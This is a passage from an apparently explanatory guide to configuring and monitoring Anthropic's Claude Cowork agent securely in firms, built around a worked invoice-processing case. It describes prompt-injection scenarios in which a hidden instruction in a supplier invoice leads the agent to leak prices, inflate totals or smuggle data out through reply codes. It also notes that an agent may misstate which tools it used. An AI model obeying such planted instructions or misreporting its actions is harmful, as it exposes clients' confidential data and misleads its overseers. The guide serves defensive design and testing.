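Transcripts leave out images and PDFs, so an instruction hidden in a scanned invoice may be missing even though the agent read it. By default they also cut off each tool result at 10,000 bytes, roughly 10,000 characters of plain English text, according to Harmonic. An administrator can raise the limit to about a megabyte. Transcripts also omit activity on the computer that never reaches Anthropic's servers, and organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA settings get no transcripts of local sessions.

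Telemetry has improved since Cowork's early months. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced events that show whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action, with an account identifier that matches the Compliance API's records. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists user and session identifiers among the fields in every event. Newer desktop versions also send the permission mode and the classifier's verdict. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork denies the action if the verdict is "unavailable", which means the check could not run.

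With those fields, an administrator can see which teams rely on Auto and how often the classifier intervenes. Anthropic says telemetry includes the text of prompts only if the firm's capture settings allow it. Full capture helps an investigation but copies salaries and customer details into the monitoring system, which then needs its own protection.

A telemetry feed can be empty even when the agent has been active. Harmonic reports that older versions of the desktop application send no events from cloud sessions and give no error. The same happens if the firm's collector accepts only a connection type that Cowork does not support. After setting up telemetry, an administrator should run a harmless task in each kind of session and confirm that its events arrive.

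### When Cowork entered the Compliance API

Early versions of Harmonic's guide called the lack of Cowork records a complete blind spot that no setting could fix. The September version reverses this, saying that Cowork session records became generally available on 26 August 2026.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* confirms that the API covers Cowork on desktop, web and mobile for Enterprise customers, but describes the coverage as a beta. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the release of coverage for local Claude Code sessions to 11 August. The sources are consistent with a release in early or mid August and general availability two weeks later, but only Harmonic gives the date of general availability.

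A firm should turn on the Compliance API before its first pilot. The API's activity feed starts on the day the firm enables it, so a firm that waits for an incident will have no feed for the weeks before it. Team and individual plans do not have the API, and the ordinary audit log still contains no Cowork events on any plan.

### Why an authorised call can hide an injection

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the bookkeeper's agent follows it by emailing a price list to the supplier. The mail connector has valid credentials, and the firm has allowed the tool that sends email. Telemetry records that the tool ran, that it succeeded and that the classifier approved it, just as it would for an email the bookkeeper had asked for.

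A transcript can preserve more, because it may include the invoice text containing the instruction. But someone has to suspect the session and read the transcript, and the relevant line may be in an image or past the cut-off. Hyrax also points out that activity records cannot show whether the agent should have had its access.

Looking for unexpected actions is more promising than looking for hostile text. The monthly invoice job should list one folder, read files, write one spreadsheet and save one draft. A firm could set an alert for any other tool call during that task or, if its telemetry captures recipients, for a message to an address outside the company. The alert would work even if the injected instruction was in a scanned page that no transcript preserved. It would not catch an injection that only changes a total, because that attack uses the same tools as the normal job.

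## Choosing controls: tiers, postures and a worked case

A firm can choose its controls one harm at a time. It names the harm, finds the boundary the harm has to cross, chooses a setting that blocks or limits the crossing, and records the remaining risk. An alert on unexpected tool calls won't catch a false total in the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, so her firm needs another control for that harm, such as comparing the total with purchase orders.

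Suppose the harm is that a dishonest supplier obtains other suppliers' prices. The supplier's hidden instruction has to enter the session record, and the prices then have to leave. The firm can't keep the instruction out, because the agent's job is to read invoices. It can block the connector's send tool, but the prices could still leave through webmail in the browser, web requests from the sandbox or any shared folder. The firm has to work through these routes until it has closed or decided to accept every one it knows of.

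PromptArmor divides the settings into four layers, which can help a firm find routes it has missed:

- restrict data sources, for example by not connecting Slack
- govern the approved sources, for example by letting only administrators add skills
- restrict actions, for example by limiting the sites where the agent may click
- restrict output surfaces, for example by turning off link previews in Slack

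All four layers concern hostile content. A firm that used them as its only checklist would overlook a misread scan or an overwritten file, so it also needs backups and a check on results.

Settings can depend on one another, so the whole combination is worth testing on the actual job before a rollout. PromptArmor found that Cowork plugins need skills, and that skills need a code-execution setting whose label suggests it affects only chat. Administrators who turned that setting off as a precaution would also disable their own company's approved plugins.

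PromptArmor also advises firms to document the risks they accept and the conditions under which they would turn Cowork off. That record needs an owner and a review date because the product changes often. PromptArmor, which sells a service that tracks these changes, issued more than 100 alerts about Claude between January and June.

### Enforced limits, checks, policies and instructions

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule every time, from probabilistic ones such as classifiers, which only make a bad outcome less likely. It recommends against relying on detection alone. Firms also use human approval, written policies and instructions to the model, and each can fail in a different way:

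| Kind of control | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | The connector's send tool is blocked | The software has a flaw, or another route is open |
| Automatic check | A classifier reviews each action | The classifier misses some harmful actions |
| Human approval | A person confirms each message | The person approves without reading |
| Written policy | Staff may connect only the invoice folder | Someone forgets or ignores the rule |
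| Instruction to the model | "Never send mail without asking" | An injection overrides it, or the model misjudges |

Pluto Security offers standing instructions that users can paste into Cowork's settings, but warns that they "aren't a security boundary". It reports that good instructions make casual attacks less likely to succeed, though it gives no figures. Adding them takes almost no effort, so a firm may as well use them, but it shouldn't give the agent more access because of them.

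The same rule can be a policy in one version of a product and an enforced limit in another. Standard Cowork has no administrator switch for scheduled tasks, so a firm can only forbid them in writing. Anthropic's *Configuration reference* lists such a switch for the version of Claude Desktop that runs models through a provider the customer chooses.

Some controls are weaker than they sound. In the provider-hosted version, an administrator can set a tool to "ask", so that every call Claude makes to it needs approval. But Anthropic notes that a plugin's hook can answer the request in the user's place, so a firm that relies on human approval there also has to restrict hooks.

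### Tiers, postures and profiles compared

PromptArmor, Harmonic Security and Anthropic have each published three packages of settings. Anthropic's profiles (Standard, Restricted and Locked down) cover only the provider-hosted version, and Anthropic calls them examples to adjust. Each cell in the table lists settings from the loosest package to the strictest. PromptArmor's summary of Tier 3 is looser on folders and the browser than its list of settings, and the table uses the list.

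| Decision | Tier 1 / Tier 2 / Tier 3 | Open / Controlled / Lockdown | Standard / Restricted / Locked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork itself | On / on / on | On / on / off | On / on / on |
| Local folders | Allowed / allowed / users told not to connect any | User's choice under a policy / named folders only / none | No limit set / one folder / one folder |
| Sandbox network | On / package sites and approved addresses / none | Broad allowlist / none, or package sites and tested addresses / none | Not set / the firm's own addresses / none |
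| Browser | On / on with a blocklist / off | On with a blocklist / off, or a short allowlist / off | Not set in any profile |
| Connectors | Chosen by the organisation / same / none | User's choice / approved, with write tools blocked / none | Users may add their own / not set / not set |
| Local MCP servers and extensions | Allowlist / allowlist / none | Allowlist plus reviewed requests / allowlist / none | Signed extensions / none / none |
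| Skills and plugins | Users' own / approved only / none | Users' own / approved only / none | Not set / not set / users can't create skills |
| Approval | Not set / no skipping of approvals / same | Auto allowed, Skip discouraged / Manual or Auto / not applicable | Not set in any profile |
| Logging | Telemetry in all three | Telemetry and transcripts / same, with weekly review / watch for personal accounts | Telemetry in all three |

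The strictest packages differ most because they address different problems. Harmonic Security wrote Lockdown for organisations that aren't ready to use Cowork, such as those waiting for Anthropic to cover it in the contract that US health-privacy law requires. Most of the checklist covers ways to stop staff from using Cowork anyway. PromptArmor's Tier 3 is for firms that want a mostly self-contained assistant with few ways for an injection to get in.

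Anthropic's Locked down profile mainly restricts where data goes. Under it, the application sends traffic only to the firm's model provider, the firm's log collector and one address that supplies software. The profile also turns off automatic updates, so the firm has to distribute security fixes itself. Despite the profile's name, a firm that is slow to do so could end up less safe than one on the Standard profile, which enforces updates within 24 hours.

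Most firms will consider the middle packages, which differ mainly in how they restrict the browser. Tier 2 allows most sites and blocks those where the user has high privileges or sensitive data. Harmonic counts both of Cowork's browsers among the highest-risk features, so its Controlled posture turns them off or limits them to a short allowlist. Harmonic's browser restrictions are the better starting point.

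Evoke Security's *Part 2*, from a guide for heads of security, supports starting the sandbox with no network access. It describes package sites as a reasonable compromise but notes that attackers can publish malicious packages there. Tier 2 allows those sites because the agent may need extra software to analyse data. For the invoice job, the firm can first check whether the sandbox's existing software is enough.

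The Open posture relies more on detection and response than on prevention. It is a poor fit for confidential data, because an injected action can look like an ordinary authorised call in a log. Harmonic recommends the posture for innovation teams and low-sensitivity work.

A firm can use several packages, and Anthropic says many organisations give different groups different configurations, such as a permissive one for an engineering pilot and a restricted one for everyone else. The guides give little evidence of how often firms choose each package. Anthropic gives no numbers, and Harmonic bases its postures on conversations with security teams, without saying how many teams or what they chose. The packages are therefore expert advice, and the guides don't show that the middle one is an industry norm.

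A package also gives little indication of whether the agent can still do the job. PromptArmor's *Claude Config Builder* instead starts with common uses in six industries and shows which settings each one needs and which would break it. A firm could begin there and then turn off everything the job doesn't need.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a quick test for deciding which jobs need the most care. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

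- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Unlike the lethal trifecta, the rule also covers changes that send no data out, so the bookkeeper's agent has all three properties even if it can save a spreadsheet but not send mail. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, the rule calls for supervision, such as human approval, for jobs that need all three. How well this works depends on how carefully the person checks what the agent is doing.

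Email is an awkward case for the rule. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks how anyone can separate untrusted spam from private mail when both sit in one inbox. An agent that can read the inbox has both A (untrusted input) and B (private data). The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting the agent to trusted senders, part of the inbox or approved recipients, and acknowledges that these limits make the agent less useful. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security firm Sophos, also notes this tension.

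An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. An agent with A and C but no private data could follow a hidden instruction to delete a shared file or publish a false notice in the firm's name. mbgsec also asks whether C includes changes to the agent's own notes. If it doesn't, an agent could satisfy the rule in each of two sessions and still carry an attacker's instruction from one to the other. Evoke Security (2025) calls part of the rule's logic faulty and quotes Meta's caution that the rule is not "a finish line".

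The rule also doesn't account for how much data an agent can access. Access to one invoice and access to every client's accounts both count as B, although the second could lead to far more damage. The rule is better suited to identifying jobs that need a full threat model than to approving the rest.

The guidance from the six cyber security agencies is stricter for a first project, limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Summarising public tax notices into an empty folder, for example, would fit. PromptArmor's approach to expanding from there is to start with Cowork off, turn it on for a pilot group with restrictive settings, record what normal activity looks like, and extend access according to the risks observed.

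### Plans, defaults and personal accounts

A firm can enforce a control only if its subscription includes it. Harmonic Security compares the plans in detail, and these five controls matter most for the method above:

| Control | Pro and Max | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Cowork off | No | For everyone at once | For chosen groups |
| Block individual connector tools | No | Yes | Yes, also by role |
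| Limit the sandbox network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieve session transcripts | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse personal accounts on the firm's network | No | No | Yes |

Team plans also have a limit of 150 seats. A larger firm can still buy Team seats for one department, but that department won't have the Enterprise controls.

Defaults matter because many administrators never change them. Team plans start with Cowork, cloud sessions and both browsers turned on, so staff may be using them before anyone has written a threat model. Enterprise administrators can give groups different roles, but Harmonic warns that a role set to "All capabilities" automatically receives every new feature Anthropic adds, which the "Only selected" setting avoids.

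When two settings conflict, the result depends on the feature. For connector approvals on Enterprise plans, Anthropic says the most restrictive layer applies. For plugins, a user in several groups gets the most permissive setting. An administrator therefore has to test with an ordinary employee's account to see which settings apply.

Some controls need device management as well as the right plan. According to Anthropic, administrators turn off local MCP servers and desktop extensions through settings on managed devices. A small firm whose staff use their own laptops may have no way to enforce those settings, even on an Enterprise plan.

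Personal accounts can bypass all of these controls. If an employee signs in to her own Pro account on a work laptop, that account's settings apply instead of the firm's limits on connectors, plugins and browsers. Harmonic says that without tenant restrictions "your admin toggles are a suggestion, not a control". Even free accounts, which lack Cowork, can use connectors, desktop extensions and code execution.

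Tenant restrictions, which make Anthropic refuse other organisations' accounts on an Enterprise customer's network, require a proxy that can decrypt traffic to Anthropic. Harmonic notes that the documented coverage includes the website and desktop application but not the mobile applications or Chrome extension. The restrictions also stop working when a laptop connects without the proxy, for example on home Wi-Fi, so the firm needs a way to route remote laptops through it.

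Team customers can block Claude's website at the proxy, but that blocks the firm's own account too. They can also keep the Chrome extension off managed browsers, which closes only one route to personal accounts. For a firm with confidential data on its laptops, control over personal accounts may be a better reason to pay for Enterprise than any setting inside Cowork.

The provider-hosted version has a similar gap. Users can't edit a configuration that device management installs, but Anthropic says they can leave it by signing in to claude.ai unless the firm restricts the device to the provider-hosted version. A firm could deploy the Locked down profile and miss this extra setting.

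Account management affects enforcement too. PromptArmor recommends single sign-on, which makes staff log in through the firm's directory. It also recommends synchronising accounts with that directory automatically, so that people who leave lose access at once, and preventing staff from creating separate Claude organisations with company email addresses.

### What a NIST mapping shows

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides work on AI risk into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which contain 19 categories. PromptArmor marks 5 of these categories as covered by its Tier 1, 14 by Tier 2 and 18 by Tier 3.

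These counts don't measure safety. They rise mostly as the tiers turn features off, but Measure is about assessing and tracking risks, and turning off plugins doesn't test anything. A mark shows that a setting is relevant to a category, not that the firm has done what the category requires or that fewer injections would succeed. Some of PromptArmor's other entries, such as staff training and an incident plan, require ongoing human work that no setting can replace.

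A mapping is still useful for finding gaps and organising evidence. Tier 1 has no marks under Measure, which should prompt a firm to ask who is testing its agent. An auditor can also use the mapping to find the setting that supports a claim.

NIST's older security frameworks still apply to the infrastructure, but the Frontier Model Forum says the model and harness can fail in ways traditional security methods weren't designed for. For example, an agent might enter a false total through a valid account even if the firm meets every requirement on passwords and access rights.

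Audit reports and certificates need a similar check. Many firms ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls. Harmonic found no Anthropic page stating whether Anthropic's SOC 2 report or ISO certificates cover Cowork, and advises customers to get a written answer before they use Cowork with regulated data.

### An accounting firm's invoice agent

An invented accounting firm employs 400 people. Twelve of them keep the books for client companies, whose suppliers send about 3,000 invoices a month to one shared mailbox. The firm wants an agent to read the invoices and fill in the clients' ledgers. It begins with three lists:

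- Assets: the ledgers, suppliers' bank details, each client's confidential figures, other mail in the shared mailbox, and the firm's ability to send mail in its own name.
- Untrusted inputs: every message and attachment, including links and images, as well as anything a colleague forwards from outside.
- Possible actions: reading mail, running code, saving files, posting ledger entries, sending mail and opening web pages.

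The job has all three of Meta's properties. It also goes beyond the six agencies' advice, and Anthropic advises against giving Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents. The firm can still go ahead, but it should record that decision and who made it. The firm should start with copies of last year's invoices, because it already knows the right entries and no mistake can reach a live ledger.

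The most important control is an ordinary import program outside Cowork. The agent only writes proposed entries to a spreadsheet, and the program checks them and posts them to the ledger. The program takes bank details only from the firm's own supplier list, rejects unknown suppliers and duplicates, and holds any invoice that doesn't match a purchase order. A hidden instruction can't override these rules, because the program treats everything in the spreadsheet as data.

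The firm chooses an Enterprise plan. Team seats for the twelve bookkeepers would be enough for the work itself, but the firm would have no transcripts and couldn't refuse personal accounts on its network. It then chooses these settings:

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where sessions run | Locally, on managed laptops | Device settings then cover the VM as well as the application |
| Folder | One working folder, with a new file for each batch | An error can't spread into older batches |
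| Mail connector | Read-only access to a separate mailbox that holds copies of the invoices | Other client correspondence stays out of reach |
| Sandbox network | None | The job doesn't need outside addresses |
| Browsers, web search and screen control | Off | Each is another way in or out |
| Add-ons | One skill that the firm wrote | The agent needs account codes but no outside software |
| Memory and scheduled tasks | Memory off, scheduled tasks forbidden by policy | An instruction shouldn't return in a later session or run unattended |
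| Approval | Auto while the agent reads and fills in the file | Staff can save their attention for the import |
| Logging | Transcripts, telemetry and alerts on unusual tools | The firm needs a record from the first day |

An ordinary mail rule copies messages with attachments into the separate mailbox. The firm has to make sure the connector signs in with an account that can open only this mailbox, or the agent will have access to a bookkeeper's own mail too. The firm also blocks the connector's draft, send and delete tools. Anthropic explains that Cowork will also ask for approval of reading tools if the connector doesn't label them as read-only, so the pilot should check for unnecessary prompts.

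Staff then review the entries that the import program has held. If the program holds 5% of the 3,000 monthly entries (an invented rate), staff have 150 to review, which takes five hours at two minutes each. Checking all 3,000 would take 100 hours. Reviewers should compare each entry with the original invoice, not with the agent's summary.

The firm could also check a random sample of 100 of the 2,850 entries that passed. If 1% of those entries were wrong, the sample would contain at least one error about 63% of the time, so sampling is a good way to find an agent that often misreads scans. It is a poor way to find a single attack, because the sample would include any particular poisoned invoice only 3.5% of the time.

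### Testing the design against a poisoned invoice

Suppose one invoice contains a hidden instruction, and assume the agent follows it. The firm can now go through what an attacker might want:

| Aim of the instruction | What blocks or limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send other clients' invoices to the supplier | No sending tool, network access or browser | Flaws in those controls |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The import program uses the firm's own list | A person could still be tricked into changing the list |
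| Enter a higher total | The entry won't match the purchase order | Invoices without a purchase order, and small differences that the rules allow |
| Put one client's figures in another's ledger | The import program accepts only fixed fields, with no free text | A few digits hidden in an invoice number |
| Damage other entries | Each batch has its own file, and the firm keeps earlier versions | Errors within the current batch |

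The sandbox's network rules don't cover web fetch, and Willison reported a flaw in that tool's own limit on addresses. The firm should therefore list web fetch among the remaining risks.

The weakest point is an invoice without a purchase order, such as a one-off repair bill. No rule can verify its total, so the firm decides to hold all such invoices for a person to review. This adds work, but it also catches wrong entries that involve no attacker, such as when a supplier openly prints an inflated total or the agent reads a 1 as a 7.

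The firm's record of remaining risks includes flaws in the VM or the connector, errors small enough to pass the rules, reviewers who stop paying attention, and scheduled tasks that someone creates despite the policy. The firm assigns each risk to a named person and sets conditions for stopping, such as any unexplained tool call or an error rate above the staff's rate before the agent was introduced. It has to measure that earlier rate during the pilot to have a baseline for comparison.

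With these controls, the firm doesn't get everything it wanted. Staff still have to download invoices from supplier portals, start each batch themselves and approve the import. The agent can't work overnight or correct an entry after posting. If most of the invoices came through portals, the firm would save little time, and it might reasonably decide against using an agent.

### If the agent must also reply to suppliers

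Later, the firm wants the agent to answer suppliers, for example when an invoice lacks a purchase order number. Replies can carry data out of the firm, and the recipient may be the person who planted the hidden instruction. A list of approved recipients, one of the Frontier Model Forum's suggestions, wouldn't help here, because the dishonest supplier would be on it.

The smallest change is to unblock the draft tool and have a person send each message. If one invoice in ten needs an answer, that means 300 drafts a month. The reviewer has to check each draft's text and attachments for another client's data, and she may stop looking closely after a few dozen harmless ones.

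Fixed replies are safer. The agent chooses one of four codes: received, purchase order missing, duplicate, or a colleague will be in touch. An ordinary program then sends the matching text to the address in the firm's supplier list. The agent can't add words or attachments, so an injection could leak information only through the agent's choice of code.

With four possible codes, each reply carries two bits. An eight-digit account number contains about 27 bits, so an attacker would need at least 14 invoices to extract it, and 14 odd replies to one supplier would probably attract attention. The firm can reduce this risk further by limiting how many automatic replies each supplier gets in a month.

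If the firm needs replies in free text, it could have a program pass each invoice to a separate session that can't open the mailbox or the working folder. The only supplier information in that session would be what the supplier had already sent. This removes property B and satisfies the Rule of Two, but the firm would have to build this setup itself, because the mail connector gives the agent the whole mailbox. Even then, an injected agent could promise early payment in the firm's name.

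For routine questions, the fixed replies are the best choice. The fourth code sends everything else to a bookkeeper, who writes the answer herself.

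## How far the guides can be relied on

The accounting firm's design depends on the settings working as the guides describe. For example, the firm turned off web search, but PromptArmor says web search is always on in Cowork. If that were true, a route the firm believed it had closed would still be open. The guides contain several conflicts like this, some outdated statements, and a few that were probably never right.

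### Four kinds of claim

A single paragraph in a guide can mix four kinds of claim, and each needs its own check:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor documentation | Anthropic's page says owners can turn off web search | The current version of the page, then a test in the firm's own organisation |
| The author's own test | PromptArmor tried out a browser blocklist | A repeat with the same plan, settings and software version |
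| Disclosed vulnerability | PromptArmor showed that files could leave through Anthropic's API | The vendor's confirmation, or a CVE record that lists the affected versions |
| Advice | Harmonic suggests allowing five to ten trusted sites | Whether the facts behind it still hold and whether it suits the job |

Vendor documentation is the best source for what a setting should do, but it doesn't show that the setting works, and it can contradict itself. Harmonic Security ends its guide with nine questions that Anthropic's pages answer inconsistently or not at all, including whether telemetry contains the text of prompts by default.

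An author's own tests can reveal things that vendors don't mention. Pluto Security found that some of Cowork's local log files remained on the computer after the user deleted the session, and that any user or program on the machine could read them. Pluto ran these tests during the research preview, so the results may not apply to the current version. A firm that uses local sessions can repeat the tests in a few minutes by deleting a practice session and looking for its logs.

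Disclosed vulnerabilities are often easier to confirm than advice, because the vendor has to decide whether to repair them. Anthropic's engineers describe the January file theft and its repair in detail, although they don't name PromptArmor. Advice is harder to check because it also depends on how much risk a firm accepts. PromptArmor advised against using Cowork for regulated work largely because the Compliance API had no Cowork records. Those records now exist, so a firm has to decide whether PromptArmor's other reasons are strong enough to rule Cowork out.

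Agreement between guides is weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Pluto and PromptArmor both say that the Compliance API excludes Cowork, but both took this from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's June architecture page for administrators contained the same statement. Both guides became outdated on this point when Anthropic extended the API to cover Cowork.

### What the authors sell

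PromptArmor sells assessments of AI vendors, alerts about product changes and help with setting up Claude. Harmonic invites readers to book its help and promotes its own guardrails for AI use. Security firms benefit when readers think Cowork is dangerous and hard to configure. Anthropic benefits when customers feel safe enough to use it, and when those who need stronger controls choose its Enterprise plan.

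These interests don't make a claim false. PromptArmor demonstrated the file theft two days after Cowork's launch, and Anthropic's repair protected customers who had never paid PromptArmor. Pluto's researchers disclosed several serious flaws in MCP servers. One server accepted commands without a login, which let an attacker take over Nginx, a widely used web server program. Anthropic's engineers published the results of their phishing exercise, even though they do little to help sales.

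Commercial interest is more likely to affect which facts an author emphasises and which remedy the author puts first. Snyk's headline for its skills audit, for example, was far more alarming than the technical report behind it. Readers can ask whether a cheaper remedy would do the same job. A firm could follow changes to Cowork by reading Anthropic's two changelogs, as Harmonic recommends, instead of paying for alerts.

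### Turning off web search

Administrators can turn off web search for Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's current instructions for administrators and its help page on risks both say that one setting under Capabilities covers both chat and Cowork. Pluto and Harmonic are therefore right about the current product, and PromptArmor's statement is wrong or out of date.

The conflict also affects PromptArmor's strictest tier. Its summary says web search stays on in Cowork, and its list of settings tells administrators to turn off web search under Capabilities, saying this affects only chat. According to Anthropic's current account, a firm that follows the list will also turn off search in Cowork. That is safer, but staff who expected web search there won't have it.

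A firm that turns off web search still has to consider web fetch. PromptArmor reported on 29 May that administrators could use the network allowlist to control which sites Cowork fetches from search results. Anthropic's pages conflict on this, so a firm should test web fetch separately.

### Finding a switch for Dispatch

PromptArmor tells administrators to turn off a setting called "Enable Dispatch" under the organisation's Cowork settings. It gives what looks like the setting's on-screen description, so its researchers probably saw the switch. The same firm's interactive checklist, *Configure Claude for your organization*, also lists the setting, but that isn't independent confirmation.

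Harmonic says Anthropic documents no administrator switch for Dispatch on any plan. In one table, Harmonic also says that no switch exists, but a lack of documentation can't establish that. Anthropic's administrator page describes settings for cloud sessions, browsers, Auto mode and connectors but doesn't mention one for Dispatch, and its help page on Dispatch doesn't describe an administrator switch either.

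Both firms could have reported accurately what they found, since Cowork's features reach different plans in phases, according to Backslash Security, which recommends reviewing the live administrator settings. It is unclear from the published sources whether every organisation has the switch for Dispatch, so an owner has to look for it. If it is there, she can turn it off and check that Dispatch stops working for an ordinary user. If it is missing and staff have Dispatch, the organisation needs a written rule on its use.

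### Endpoint software as the main monitor

Pluto recommended endpoint monitoring as the "primary visibility layer" for Cowork. At the time, Cowork kept its history and logs on the user's computer, and the Compliance API had no Cowork records. EDR software could watch those files even though it could not see inside the VM. In September, however, Harmonic called EDR "not a viable detection layer".

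According to Anthropic's current instructions, administrators can now run their EDR sensor, the component that collects activity data, inside the VM on the user's computer for local sessions. The sensor reports to the same console as the firm's other sensors. The feature is in beta on macOS and Windows and doesn't cover cloud sessions.

Endpoint software can therefore be a useful live monitor for firms that keep Cowork on managed laptops, as the accounting firm does, but it can't be the main monitor for firms that use cloud sessions, the default on Team plans. The accounting firm should try the beta but keep its transcripts and alerts, because a sensor may not show why the agent opened a file.

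### Outdated and mistaken statements

PromptArmor last updated its guide on 12 June and Harmonic on 14 September. Both contain statements that no longer match Anthropic's instructions:

| Guide | Statement | Anthropic's current position |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | The Compliance API excludes Cowork | It captures Cowork sessions on web, desktop and mobile |
| PromptArmor | Administrators can't control Cowork by role | Enterprise plans can grant it to chosen groups |
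| Harmonic Security | Anthropic's health-privacy contract excludes Cowork | On a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, it covers sessions in the desktop application after the firm applies a special local configuration |
| Harmonic Security | Organisations with HIPAA settings get no transcripts of local sessions | They can retrieve up to 30 days of them |

A guide's update date doesn't show that its author checked every sentence that day. PromptArmor's question-and-answer section still calls Cowork a research preview, two months after its general release. The section also says role-based controls are unavailable, while another part of the guide tells administrators to set Cowork access by role.

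Some claims were already wrong when they were published. Earlier versions of Harmonic's guide listed a setting, `excludePromptFromTelemetry`, that was supposed to keep prompts out of event records. Harmonic now says that Anthropic doesn't document the setting and that it appears never to have existed. A firm that relied on it could have copied confidential prompts into its monitoring system while believing it had prevented this. Harmonic also withdrew a technical explanation of how Claude keeps a computer awake, which it had wrongly presented as Anthropic's documentation.

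Harmonic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, because anyone who used an earlier version can see what to change. But the case also shows that an exact name or a precise technical detail does not prove that a setting exists.

The current guide still contradicts itself about memory. Its main text says, quoting Anthropic, that Claude's memory reflects the deletion of a conversation, but its deployment checklist says memory entries survive the deletion. The main text is probably right because it quotes the vendor, but someone cleaning up after memory poisoning shouldn't depend on that. The affected user can delete the false entry directly in the memory settings. To find out which statement is right, she could have Claude remember a harmless invented fact in a cloud session, delete the conversation and see whether the entry disappears.

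PromptArmor's strictest tier has a similar problem with local folders. The summary says work in a local folder remains available, but the list of required settings says to disable it. The guide labels this a user-level setting, so the instruction amounts to asking each user not to connect a folder. To enforce a limit, a firm can use the managed setting for permitted folders and test it with a folder that isn't permitted.

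### The browser blocklist test

PromptArmor recommends a blocklist to keep Claude in Chrome away from password managers, billing pages and other sensitive sites, but reports that in its tests the list "did not appear to restrict access". It also saw inconsistent behaviour from the setting that allows or denies all sites by default. An allowlist depends on that setting, so switching to one wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem.

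The guide doesn't say which sites PromptArmor tried, how often, or with which version of the extension. The list may have been faulty, or the researchers may have tested it before their change took effect. The finding is therefore a good reason to test the list, but it doesn't show that the list fails for everyone.

Harmonic's September guide recommends site lists but does not report a retest, and Anthropic's administrator page describes browser controls but does not give test results. Neither document shows whether Anthropic has fixed the problem PromptArmor found.

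A firm can test the list with a harmless public page. An ordinary user first confirms that Claude can open the page. An administrator then blocks it, and the user tries again in a new session, in both Chrome and the built-in browser. If Claude can still read the page, the firm shouldn't rely on the list to protect its payroll site. According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude in Chrome, an owner can turn the extension off entirely. The owner has to turn off the built-in browser separately.

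### Checking a setting before relying on it

The same method works for most settings:

1. Write down the expected result for one plan, one kind of session and one group of users, such as "A bookkeeper's local session can't search the web."
2. Read the vendor's current page and changelog, then find the setting in the live administrator console.
3. Sign in as an ordinary user. Owners keep full access regardless of the limits on other roles, so their accounts can give misleading results.
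4. With the setting permissive, confirm that a harmless version of the action works.
5. Restrict the setting, wait for the change to take effect, start a new session and repeat the action.
6. Try other routes to the same result, such as a cloud session or the other browser.
7. Check the logs to see which tools ran, and record the date, software version and result.

The permissive test in step 4 matters because an action can fail for unrelated reasons. If a network fault had already made web search unavailable, a failed search would not show whether the setting works. Waiting also matters, because Harmonic reports that changes to role permissions can take up to 15 minutes to reach users.

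The agent's account of what it did is poor evidence. If a user asks Claude for today's exchange rate with web search off, it might guess a figure or open a page in a browser. It might also say that it can't search when the tool is available. The tool records show whether a search ran.

If the bookkeeper's session runs even one search, the firm can't rely on the setting. Successful blocks are weaker evidence that the setting works. If failures were random and independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14% after 20 blocks in a row, at 95% confidence. But software settings often fail only under particular conditions, such as in one browser or on one plan, so five attempts under different conditions will usually reveal more than 20 identical ones.

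The firm should repeat the test after a major update or a change in defaults, and before giving the agent access to more sensitive data. Harmonic warned, for example, that configuration keys Anthropic had renamed would fall back to restrictive values after 7 October 2026. A permitted tool could then stop working at a firm that still used the old names, even though it had changed nothing.
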